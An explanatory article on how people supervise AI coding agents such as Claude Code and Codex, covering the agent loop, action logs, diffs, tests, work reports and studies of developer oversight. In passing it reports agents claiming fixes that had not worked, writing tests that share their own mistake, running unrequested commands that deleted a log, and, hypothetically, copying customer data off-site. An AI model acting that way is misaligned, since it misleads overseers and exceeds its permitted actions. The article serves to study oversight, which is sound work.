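# Supervising AI coding agents: reviewing their work and checking that it was done as requested

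## What a coding agent does and what it hands back for review

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the result. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works directly on the developer's files. It stops seconds or minutes later, leaving changed code and a short message about what it did. Supervising the agent means setting limits beforehand, finding out afterwards what it actually did, and deciding whether the result is good enough to keep.

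With older code-completion tools, the programmer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion on the spot. An agent leaves more to supervise because it takes a goal, plans the changes, edits the files, runs the code and tries again if something breaks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, call this change a redistribution of work between developers and AI systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates the split from about 400,000 sessions with the company's own product, each a continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, from the first request to the last reply. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A language model attributed the decisions by reading the transcripts, so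 the exact percentages deserve little weight. If they are roughly right, a supervisor first sees most of the choices in the code when reviewing it.

### The agent loop

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop. The agent has two main parts. One is a language model, which can only produce text and so cannot open a file itself. The other is the harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model and can act on the computer.

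Suppose an online shop owner tells a coding agent, "Make delivery free on orders of £50 or more." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, and Claude Code follows the same general pattern.

1. The harness assembles a long text for the model: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and, at the end, the owner's request.
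2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured instruction to do one thing, for instance to search the files for the word "delivery".
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the output to the text.
4. The model receives the whole text again, now longer, and produces the next call: open this file, change that line, run the tests. If a test fails, the failure message becomes part of the text too, and the next call may be a repair.
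5. At some point the model produces a message for the owner instead of a tool call. The harness displays it and hands control back.

A turn is everything from the owner's request to that closing message. The loop stops when the model stops producing tool calls, and nothing in the loop establishes that the task is complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a test of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found the task solved in only 44% of them.

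A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version and continues. In Codex, the condensed version includes an encrypted item, so a supervisor cannot read it to check whether an instruction from the start of the session was kept.

### How much work one request sets off

Most requests to a coding agent lead to only a few tool calls. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged about 4,300 sessions of their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex and counted a median of 2 tool calls per request. The mean was higher, at 10.8, because one request in ten led to 30 or more calls and one in a hundred led to 113 or more. The sample is narrow, since it consists of 43 developers recording themselves, but other sources report similar averages. Anthropic found around 10 actions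 per prompt, sometimes over 100. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Those sessions contained 2 million tool calls and 229,000 prompts, or just under nine calls per prompt. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average of 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 user-written messages per Claude Code session, or about nine calls per message.

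The figures for how long a turn takes agree less closely. Baumann and colleagues put the median Claude Code turn at about 20 seconds and the 90th percentile at under a minute and a half, with one turn in a thousand lasting 55 minutes or more. In a February 2026 analysis, Anthropic reported a median of around 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile that rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Zhu and colleagues report a mean of 4.3 minutes per request. Baumann and colleagues' means, 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 for requests to explain or test it, are hard to reconcile with their own percentiles. It seems safe to conclude that a developer could watch most turns from beginning to end, and that a few turns last 45 minutes or more.

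By Anthropic's count, Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, and a typical session has about four turns, so the reviewer has nearly 10,000 words to read at the end.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents also make bigger changes than people do. It comes from pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review before they join the main code. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compared pull requests meant to make software faster, and found a median of 130.5 changed lines in those by agents against 81.0 in those by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests touched slightly fewer files than people's, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. An individual change may therefore be no harder to understand than before, but the total volume of code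 can grow sharply. Ferris and Bonilla cite a participant in a study of practitioners, whose weekly output had gone from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

### Four things to inspect

When the turn ends, the shop owner or her developer can review the action log, the diff, the test results and the agent's work report.

The action log, which research papers often call a trajectory, is the step-by-step record of the session. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex both log the user's and agent's messages, the exact wording and result of every tool call, and the time of each event by default. This makes the log the best evidence of what happened and in what order. A reviewer can use it to check whether the tests ran, and whether they ran before or after the last edit to the code.

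The log is a much weaker record of the agent's reasons. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, both products encrypt the model's reasoning text, and Bolin's example from Codex has a short readable summary beside the encrypted part. Practice varies, though, and the SWE-chat collection includes reasoning from more than 6,600 sessions. The log also records what a command printed, which may not show everything the command did. For example, a command that deletes a folder can finish without printing anything. A reader who wants to know what the person authorised also has to distinguish that person's messages from automatic ones, because the harness sends reminders and other generated text to the model under the label "user". *TraceDance* found that people had written only about three quarters of the messages with that label in Claude Code, and under a third in another agent, OpenClaw.

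The diff lists the lines of code added, removed or changed. For the shop it might be four lines long. Programmers have read one another's diffs for decades, a practice they call code review. Before a change joins the main code, a colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, perhaps asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises research on ordinary code review. Mäntylä and Lassenius found in 2009 that most of the defects reviewers raise affect how easy the code is to understand and change later, not what the program visibly does. Bacchelli and Bird, studying Microsoft in 2013, found that review spreads knowledge of the project around the team, and that the reviewer's main difficulty is understanding the change. A team that relies on code review to catch an agent's functional mistakes is therefore relying on it to find the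 kind of defect that reviewers raised less often when people wrote the code.

A diff also leaves out the code that did not change. The shop may already have a function that works out delivery charges for its mobile app, and a reviewer couldn't tell from four changed lines of the website's code that the two now disagree. Among 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, Farrag found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher because the method misses many such references. These comments were more likely in projects with more code files, and people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the limitation does not seem specific to agents' work. A diff also omits anything the agent did without changing the code, such as sending an email or emptying a database.

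Fewer people may be reading diffs than the term "code review" suggests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests that had received some review, the recorded reviews came only from AI in 57.63% of cases, from both people and AI in 34.29%, and only from people in 8.08%. Maintainers can, however, read a diff without commenting.

### Test results, and a test that passes on wrong code

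An automated test is a small program that runs part of the real program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer written in advance. If they match, the test passes. Large projects have thousands of tests and run them after every change, which is the quickest way to find out if the change has broken something that used to work.

Here is code that an agent might write for the shop, followed by two tests.

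```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4

assert delivery_fee(60) == 0
assert delivery_fee(20) == 4
```

The upper part works out the delivery fee, which is zero if the order total is greater than 50 and £4 otherwise. The two lines that begin with "assert" are the tests. They check that delivery is free for a £60 order and costs £4 for a £20 order. Both tests pass, but the code is wrong because the owner said "£50 or more" and the code has "greater than 50". A customer who spends exactly £50 therefore pays for delivery.

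This is a silent defect, an error in the code that the available checks do not reveal. A third test, on an order of exactly £50, would have failed. Its result would be diagnostic evidence, meaning the result of a check that comes out differently depending on whether a particular defect is present. The tests on £60 and £20 pass whether or not the defect is there, so they provide no evidence about it, and neither would a hundred more like them (£70, £80, £15). A reviewer can learn very little from the number of passing tests without knowing what they test. Jarmak opens with much the same situation, in which the tests pass and the diff is compact, but the record still may not establish whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered.

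Software engineers call the underlying difficulty the test-oracle problem. A test needs some source of right answers, and, as Ferris and Bonilla observe, even a check that runs properly may not establish the outcome people wanted. Coding agents make this worse in one respect, because the same agent often writes both the code and the tests, and can change its own tests as it works. If the agent misreads "£50 or more" as "more than £50", it can repeat the mistake in both, and the code will pass the tests. A test that existed before the session is better evidence than one the agent wrote during it, provided the agent didn't change it, which the reviewer can check in the diff.

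### The work report

The work report is the agent's account of what it did and found. It is usually the closing message of the turn, such as "Delivery is now free on orders of £50 or more. All tests pass." It takes ten seconds to read, and a busy person will be inclined to read nothing else. It may also be the only place where the agent mentions an assumption it made or a part of the task it left undone.

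But the model that wrote the code also wrote the report, by the same process, and the harness does not compare the two. In Jarmak's proposed scheme for running agents reliably, a self-report can move work only as far as "ready for checking", and completion requires evidence from another source. It makes sense to read a work report as a list of claims to check. "All tests pass" should correspond to a command in the action log, run after the last edit, with output showing that the tests ran and how many. "Delivery is now free on orders of £50 or more" should correspond to a check on an order of £50. In the example, the first claim holds and the second does not.

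### Does it work, is it what was asked, did the agent stay within its limits

A reviewer has three separate questions to answer with this material, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

The code works if the program behaves correctly on ordinary inputs, on awkward ones such as exactly £50, and in the parts of the system that the change was not meant to affect. Tests and trying the program are the most helpful ways to check this.

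Code can follow the owner's instruction without doing what she intended, because the sentence she typed rarely describes everything she wanted. Suppose the agent fixes the comparison, so that an order of exactly £50 now ships free. The code follows her instruction. But she was thinking of customers in her own country, and parcels to Australia cost her £30 each to send. She will lose money on them, and no test based only on her instruction will find the problem. Ferris and Bonilla identify this as a difference between agents and compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions for the machine. Unlike a compiler, an agent has to infer what an underspecified request means, so programmers can't assume it's safe to stop reading agents' code just because they long ago stopped checking compiled output line by line.

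Someone who knows the business has to supply the intention behind the work, because it isn't in the log, the diff or the tests. That person need not be a programmer. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then catches the month-end case that the script gets wrong.

Whatever the quality of its code, an agent also has to stay within limits on its actions, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the internet, install software or read customer records. The harness enforces some of these limits and only passes others to the model as text. According to Bolin, Codex starts each conversation with a message that covers file permissions, network access and when the model should ask before running a command. Codex also has a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks certain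 actions outright. But the sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own restrictions. An instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may depend entirely on the model's tendency to follow instructions. Blocking access is a firmer safeguard. In the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, file and folder permissions, along with the design of the system, kept real patient data away from the coding agents altogether.

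The action log is the main evidence of whether an agent stayed within its limits, and the diff can mislead. For example, an agent might copy the customer database to an outside server to test a delivery rule on real orders. The finished rule would work as the owner wanted, and the diff would show no sign of the copying.

### Watching a system that is usually right

Supervising a machine that does most of the work was difficult long before coding agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues trace their study to three ideas from research on automation.

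"Ironies of Automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983, argues that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise and to step in when the automation fails. But the person learned how to step in by doing the routine work, and no longer does it. The better the automation, the less practice the supervisor gets, and the remaining failures are likely to be the hard ones. One of the twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had begun to notice this: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

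Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it is usually right. Even diligent people can become complacent, because checking takes time and each check that finds nothing makes the next seem less worthwhile. Another interviewee checked the AI's work at first, then left it to work on its own after seeing that it was good. This is often reasonable. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will be right just as often, and will have no reason to suspect a problem until the agent makes a mistake.

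The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who leave more of a task to automation become less able to understand the system's current state, and so less able to intervene well. This can happen to skilled and conscientious people. A developer who returns from a meeting to a turn with 113 tool calls does not know which approaches the agent tried and dropped, or why the code is structured as it is. She must reconstruct all this before she can judge the work.

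How far these ideas apply to software is partly an open question. The operator of an industrial plant may have seconds to act, whereas a developer who has lost track of the work can usually take the time to catch up, because the diff will still be there tomorrow. This is less true of commands that take effect at once, and catching up does not make up for lost practice. The developer also has to notice that she has lost track. Dissanayake and colleagues stress that a person can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the substance. One of their interviewees said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

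## How experienced developers oversee agents: interviews and observation

Most of what researchers know about supervision in practice comes from interviewing developers and watching them work. The most detailed account is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), for which the researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for professional work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers found that confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part.

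The interviewers asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run. They sorted the answers into four forms of oversight: limits set in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. They acknowledge that their questions partly produced this division. It is still useful because two of the four forms happen before the agent writes any code, whereas earlier research on overseeing AI mostly dealt with finding mistakes in finished output.

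### Limits set in advance

Before giving an agent a task, a developer can restrict what it can do and write standing instructions for it. One interviewee kept a deny list, a setting that blocks named actions, so the agent could never delete certain things. Others forbade particular code libraries or tested the agent in a sandbox first. One called the file that describes his project for the agent "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Another had left every setting at its default.

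Several interviewees still felt they had little control. Most steered the agent through individual requests and rarely used standing instructions. One used an agent that another team had set up, and had no say in which model it used. Others did not know what happened to the data they sent, which could include customers' data.

The harness can enforce a deny list but not an instruction file, though Dhanorkar and colleagues treat both as the same kind of control. One interviewee complained that the agent sometimes followed his instructions and sometimes would "go on a tangent and do its own stuff".

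### Joint planning

Interviewees put a lot of effort into planning because they wanted less to review and repair later. They asked the agent for a plan, questioned it (why two classes here? why this folder layout?) and revised it before allowing any edits. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the few central lines himself and let it fill in the rest. Interviewees also split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere.

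Developers find it hard to know how much to spell out for an agent. One interviewee gave the example of telling an agent working on a route-planning program that he is going from X to Y and stopping at T for a break. The agent writes code for a trip with a stop at T, but a programmer would have seen that the program needs a new input for the length of a stop. Developers can't always predict which of these inferences an agent will miss, so they over-explain simple things and still leave gaps in complicated ones.

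Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each as they worked on their own tasks, and surveyed 99 more. All 11 of the observed developers who were building something new controlled the design themselves, either by writing the plan or by revising the agent's draft. Two had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median developer in the group had the agent carry out 1.8 steps per prompt.

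Some evidence suggests that working in small pieces helps. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects they had contributed to. Developers who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. But the developers chose their own approach, and those who worked in parts also wrote more prompts and read the existing code more often, so their involvement may explain the gap as much as the size of the pieces does. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old by late 2026, and newer models may do better with a whole issue.

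### Why few developers watched the agent work

Monitoring during the run means following the agent's steps as they appear and interrupting if something goes wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely did this, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. The researchers hypothesize that good planning had made monitoring unnecessary. Developers had split their work into small tasks, so runs typically lasted a "few dozen seconds to a minute", in one interviewee's words, and it was easier to wait and look at the result. This fits the short turns in the session records. Only a few interviewees described longer runs, of 15 to 25 minutes, and some of those were for prototypes.

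Watching the agent work also helped them little. One developer found that redirecting an agent mid-task did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was. Developers instead relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation lasting half an hour or more.

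Kumar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their participants followed the agent live for 84% of prompts. Part of the difference is that their category covers "waiting for" the agent as well as following its steps, so a developer who sat looking at the screen for 30 seconds would count. Most participants were also new to such agents, and they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher. Some avoided editing the code because they feared their edits would conflict with the agent's. The two studies are compatible if developers usually stay at the screen during a short run without examining each step, but neither measured how closely anyone paid attention.

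The participants interrupted the agent in 11% of prompts. The rate was 39% when the agent took more than three actions and 9% when it took three or fewer.

Not watching the agent live is a reasonable way to save effort when it edits code, but it is riskier when the agent runs commands. One participant was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests nobody had requested, which deleted the log. Another had to give up on an issue after a long series of the agent's commands corrupted the working environment. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards would have been too late to prevent either problem.

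### Review afterwards

Interviewees talked about review more than any other form of oversight. One described reading the diff as he would a colleague's, starting with the overall shape, then the most important areas, then the details. How thoroughly they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One developer, working in an old system with many interconnected parts, checked an agent's work more strictly than a person's. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

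The main difficulty was that the reviewers had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out where and how to make a change as small as a font size. Repeated corrections made this worse, because when a developer asks for one repair, the agent may also change other parts of the code, and the developer has to review everything again.

How much of the agent's code developers read also depended on their expertise. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers. Nine reviewed every change the agent made, and the researchers describe all nine as working within their expertise, though elsewhere they list one of them as working outside it. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the running program, refused to let the agent install certain packages, and in one case went through misbehaving code with a debugger, a tool that runs a program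 step by step. The remaining developer wrote the code himself.

Developers also seem to prefer reading the code to reading the agent's explanation of it. Kumar and colleagues found that participants inspected the diff after 67% of responses that changed code, but the agent's explanation after only 31%. Five participants complained that the explanations were too long, and one overlooked a link he needed because it was buried in the text. This slightly eases the worry that busy people will read only the agent's report, but these participants knew the projects well and had a researcher watching.

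### Four shortcuts

Even experienced developers could not examine everything, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used in review.

Some developers reviewed the agent's plan instead of its work. One interviewee read the plan, objected to anything he disliked, and didn't care what the agent did in between. A plan is worth reading carefully because it is much shorter than the code and mistakes in it are easy to correct. Reviewing it is a reasonable substitute for checking the work if the plan is specific and covers only a step or two, since departures from it will then be easy to see. But this depends on the agent following the plan, and the same group of interviewees described agents going off on tangents and forgetting earlier decisions. The agent can also make mistakes when turning a correct plan into code. If the plan for the online shop is "Make delivery free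 on orders of £50 or more", the agent could still write "greater than 50", which would exclude orders of exactly £50.

Some developers treated passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. One told the agent to run the tests and show him the results, because a bad result was easier to spot than bad code. Another argued that nobody needs to look at the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the specification captures everything the designer wants. This is sound in principle, but the conditions are very hard to meet. The shop owner's specification did not mention parcels to Australia, and her tests did not include an order of exactly £50. Relying on tests works best when someone who understands the requirement has chosen the test cases, and worst when the agent wrote them and nobody has read them. A failing test is more informative than a passing one, since it at least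 gives the reviewer a place to start looking.

Some interviewees skimmed the agent's work instead of reading it closely. Before submitting any code, one looked at every method signature, the line that gives a function's name and inputs, and asked whether each function was needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to see if the main parts were present and connected. These checks can reveal a missing file, an unnecessary function or a part that connects to nothing. They will not reveal an error inside a function, because the signature is the same whether the code inside is right or wrong. The diagram may also repeat the agent's own misunderstanding, since the agent draws it.

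Developers trusted the agent when they worked with languages or libraries they didn't know. One said there was usually no choice but to trust the model about a code library they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. This trust is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to undo, or when the developer can check the program's behaviour without understanding its code. It fails when recognising the mistake requires knowledge the developer lacks, as with a security flaw that has no visible effect. One interviewee gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This helps somewhat, but two agents can misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

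The authors defend these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. They draw on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is that people with limited time and attention look for a good enough option because finding the best one would take too much of both. Agents produce more than anyone can examine, so a supervisor who insisted on complete awareness would never finish. At first, one author saw the shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as a way of coping. They settled the disagreement by going back to what the interviewees had said about their motives.

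The argument shows that supervisors need some shortcuts, but not that these four are good ones, since a developer's reason for skimming is no evidence of what skimming misses. The paper also leaves that question open, and invites discussion of which shortcuts to embrace and which need safeguards. The four are clearly not equal. Reading tests in place of code can be made much safer by improving the tests, but a developer who trusts an agent because they don't know the subject has no comparable fix, short of learning the subject or asking someone who knows it.

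### Longer tasks and several agents at once

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that small tasks made all of this easier, and they call for studies of longer ones. Research from late 2026 partly fills this gap. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their supervision as a diagram. From the results they derived seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. "Teach" means giving the agent instructions or corrections, and "update assets" means turning guidance that a developer keeps repeating into something reusable, such as an instruction file. Supervision in this model is a loop, in which a correction made during one task becomes a limit set in advance for the next.

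Park and colleagues then applied their stages to discussions among developers on Reddit. They found that developers coped with the load by focusing on planning, building up reusable guidance, and handing some of the supervision to other agents. Using a second agent this way leaves developers with less to read, but someone still has to decide how much to trust it.

Developers have more need to monitor agents when they run several at once. A developer who waits 40 seconds for one agent can look at its work as soon as it stops. With four agents, she reviews one while the other three continue, and has to remember what each is for. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 14 developers who regularly work this way, and who described coordinating and monitoring the sessions as a double burden. The practice was already fairly common in 2025, when 31 of the 99 developers in Huang and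 colleagues' survey mentioned using multiple agents.

Agents that work more independently also ask permission for more actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and compared how carefully each person reviewed code with how carefully they approved actions, such as running a command or reading a file. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These users may be reviewing code out of old habit without taking the same care over commands, whose effects may not appear in the diff.

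Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the risk evidently does not guarantee caution, but we can't tell why from the survey. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests for approval.

Asking for approval more often is unlikely to solve this. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users before designing an agent that adjusts how often it consults the developer. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible; reversible actions are safer to approve without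 much thought.

These are all self-reports, and online surveys also attract unreliable responses. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondents had answered too fast. Another sign of unreliability was a rejected answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a language model wrote it.

### Does someone have to read every line?

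Developers disagree about how closely to read an agent's code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who worked on part of a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Becker and colleagues in which 75% of experienced open-source developers said they read every line of AI-generated code.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) instead describes the key skill as giving an agent confident instructions and then confidently verifying that it has made the changes correctly. He writes that this sometimes means reading every line, but that doing so "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". His post is short and cites no data, but researchers offer his view some support. Ferris and Bonilla found exhaustive reading unrealistic in the project they studied, and Huang and colleagues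 acknowledge that agents may have improved enough since 2025 to reduce the need for it.

This disagreement is partly about why developers read code. Willison is writing about checking whether a change is correct. The interviewee who read every line did so because his colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing exactly how the code works, and he needs that knowledge in meetings. Test results can't give it to him. In Shukla and colleagues' survey, 12 of the 21 users also worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Someone who has to explain the code, extend it or be on call for it has good reason to read it even if every test passes.

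On correctness alone, Willison has the stronger argument in many cases. Trying an order of exactly £50 takes seconds and settles a question that a tired reader could get wrong. Reading also depends on the reader's skill, as shown by the developer who inspected every line of code in a language he barely knew. But a developer has to think of a check before running it, and reading can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for, such as a password written into the code or a duplicate of an existing function. Choosing which lines to read therefore matters more when a developer stops reading all of them.

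*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, may not suit the task or the user's expertise, and that an agent should present its work in whatever form is easiest to judge. That could be the page itself for a web page, or a summary of the main steps, including what happens to missing values, for a program that processes data. The web page is direct evidence of what the code produces, but the summary is another work report that somebody still has to check against the program.

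### Whether the practices catch errors

A researcher can interview a developer about how she reviews an agent's work, and watch her do it, without either of them learning what she missed. Shukla and colleagues' respondents worried about subtle bugs, but interviewees can't count bugs they haven't noticed. One developer told Huang and colleagues that agents had helped him move a project to a different software framework in three days instead of two weeks, and added, "I don't think we've caught a single bug". There may have been very few bugs, or nobody may have found them yet.

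Kumar and colleagues did record outcomes, but they counted an issue as resolved when the developer was satisfied with the fix, even if the developer had overlooked a defect. Participants who tested or debugged the code by hand resolved 53% of their issues, against 60% for those who did not, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Testing may have been useless, people may have tested mainly when something already looked wrong, or testing may have revealed defects that left them rightly dissatisfied. With 29 issues in the comparison, the difference could also be due to chance.

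To measure how many errors a reviewer finds, researchers need to know where the errors are before the review begins, so they usually insert the errors themselves.

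## What records of real sessions show going wrong

Session logs keep complaints that developers typed at the time but may later forget or choose not to mention in an interview. Some developers publish their logs along with their code, and researchers have used these logs to count what developers complain about. Most complaints are that the agent broke a rule, misunderstood the request, or claimed to have finished when it hadn't, rather than that its code was faulty. The logs don't show mistakes that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment.

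### Who is in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University collect the SWE-chat sessions from GitHub, a website where developers share code. The developers in these sessions have installed a logging tool, made by the company Entire, that saves a copy of each session alongside the project. When a developer makes a commit (a saved set of changes to the project), the tool links it to the session it came from and records whether the person or the agent wrote each line. Researchers can therefore check whether anyone kept the agent's code after the session ended.

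The September 2026 version covers 707 projects and 589 users. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire's own project. The users are volunteers who adopted a new tool early and work on public code. Company developers often work on old, poorly documented private code, where agents may fail in other ways. The group is also tiny compared with the one in another study. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of one month's use of another coding agent, GitHub Copilot, with 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions.

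The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions, and some of its figures are very different from the later ones. For example, the share of agents' code that people kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85%, so the two versions describe different groups of developers.

### How much of the agent's code people keep

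Vibe coding means letting an agent write nearly all the code and reading little or none of it. Baumann and colleagues count a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which was true of 41% of sessions. In another 25%, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. The person and the agent both contributed lines in the remaining 34%. The share of vibe coding grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

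This definition depends only on who wrote the code, so a developer who reads everything and asks the agent to make each correction counts as vibe coding, even though she is supervising closely. Users objected to the agent's work about as often in vibe coding sessions as in the others, so many of them were evidently paying some attention.

Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in the 48% of sessions that they could match clearly to a commit, then compared the result with that commit. Of the lines that agents produced, 59.4% survived. People deleted nearly 30%, and either the agent or the person rewrote the rest. To see whether people had moved the deleted code elsewhere, the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

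People kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe coding sessions and 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent's code suited the vibe coders better or the vibe coders examined it less, so a high survival rate is not necessarily a good sign.

The overall figure is probably too high, because the collection has no logs of sessions that developers gave up on without committing anything. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions gives some idea of how often people give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of apparent novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

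### Objections in nearly half of all turns

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, meaning that they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. One user asked the agent to update a project's README, and it started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the same request word for word. In another session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

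The category includes changes of mind as well as agents' mistakes, so agents don't necessarily get nearly half their turns wrong. The labelling instructions, for example, count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction. A small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback at all. With that many errors, the true share of pushback could be anywhere from about 25% to 67%.

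Users do seem to push back less on better agents, though. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real sessions into repeatable tests, with a language model playing the user, and found that agents that did better on the tasks needed far fewer corrections.

Pushback also depends on how easily the user can see a problem. It was most common, at 74%, in designing what appears on the screen and in debugging version-control records, though most of the version-control prompts came from Entire's own project. Users can see a misplaced button as soon as they open the page, but they may never complain about a delivery charge that is wrong only for orders of exactly £50.

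Many interruptions come before the agent has changed any code. In about 15% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. This suggests that many users, like the developers in the interview studies, see the plan as a good point to step in.

### More security warnings in vibe-coded commits

Baumann and colleagues also looked for security weaknesses, which users may not notice. They ran Semgrep, which searches code for patterns associated with such weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the changed files.

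| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Person and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced warnings at nearly four times the rate of commits that people wrote alone. Some warnings concerned serious weaknesses, such as code that lets an attacker run commands on the machine. But a warning means only that the code matches a pattern, and one rule produced a third of the new warnings. That rule flags automated builds that use somebody else's script and identify it by a version label, which the script's owner can later attach to different code. The risk is real, but it comes from a setting in a configuration file, so these warnings are weak evidence of how securely an agent writes a program.

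The comparison may also be misleading because copied or automatically generated files could have lowered the human rate without making anyone's code safer. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for people alone, so vibe-coded commits can only have contributed a few per cent of the added lines. Most of the lines must have come from commits without agent-written code, some of them presumably very large, and large commits often consist of copied or generated files. The gap is a good reason to run a security scanner on agents' code, but it doesn't show that the code is "four times less secure".

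### How Tang and colleagues found 16,118 breakdowns

Pushback counts measure how often users object but not what they object to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objections by type. It combines 5,785 sessions from the April release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers published using another logging tool, SpecStory. Some sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and others at the command line, where the user types to an agent such as Claude Code in a text window.

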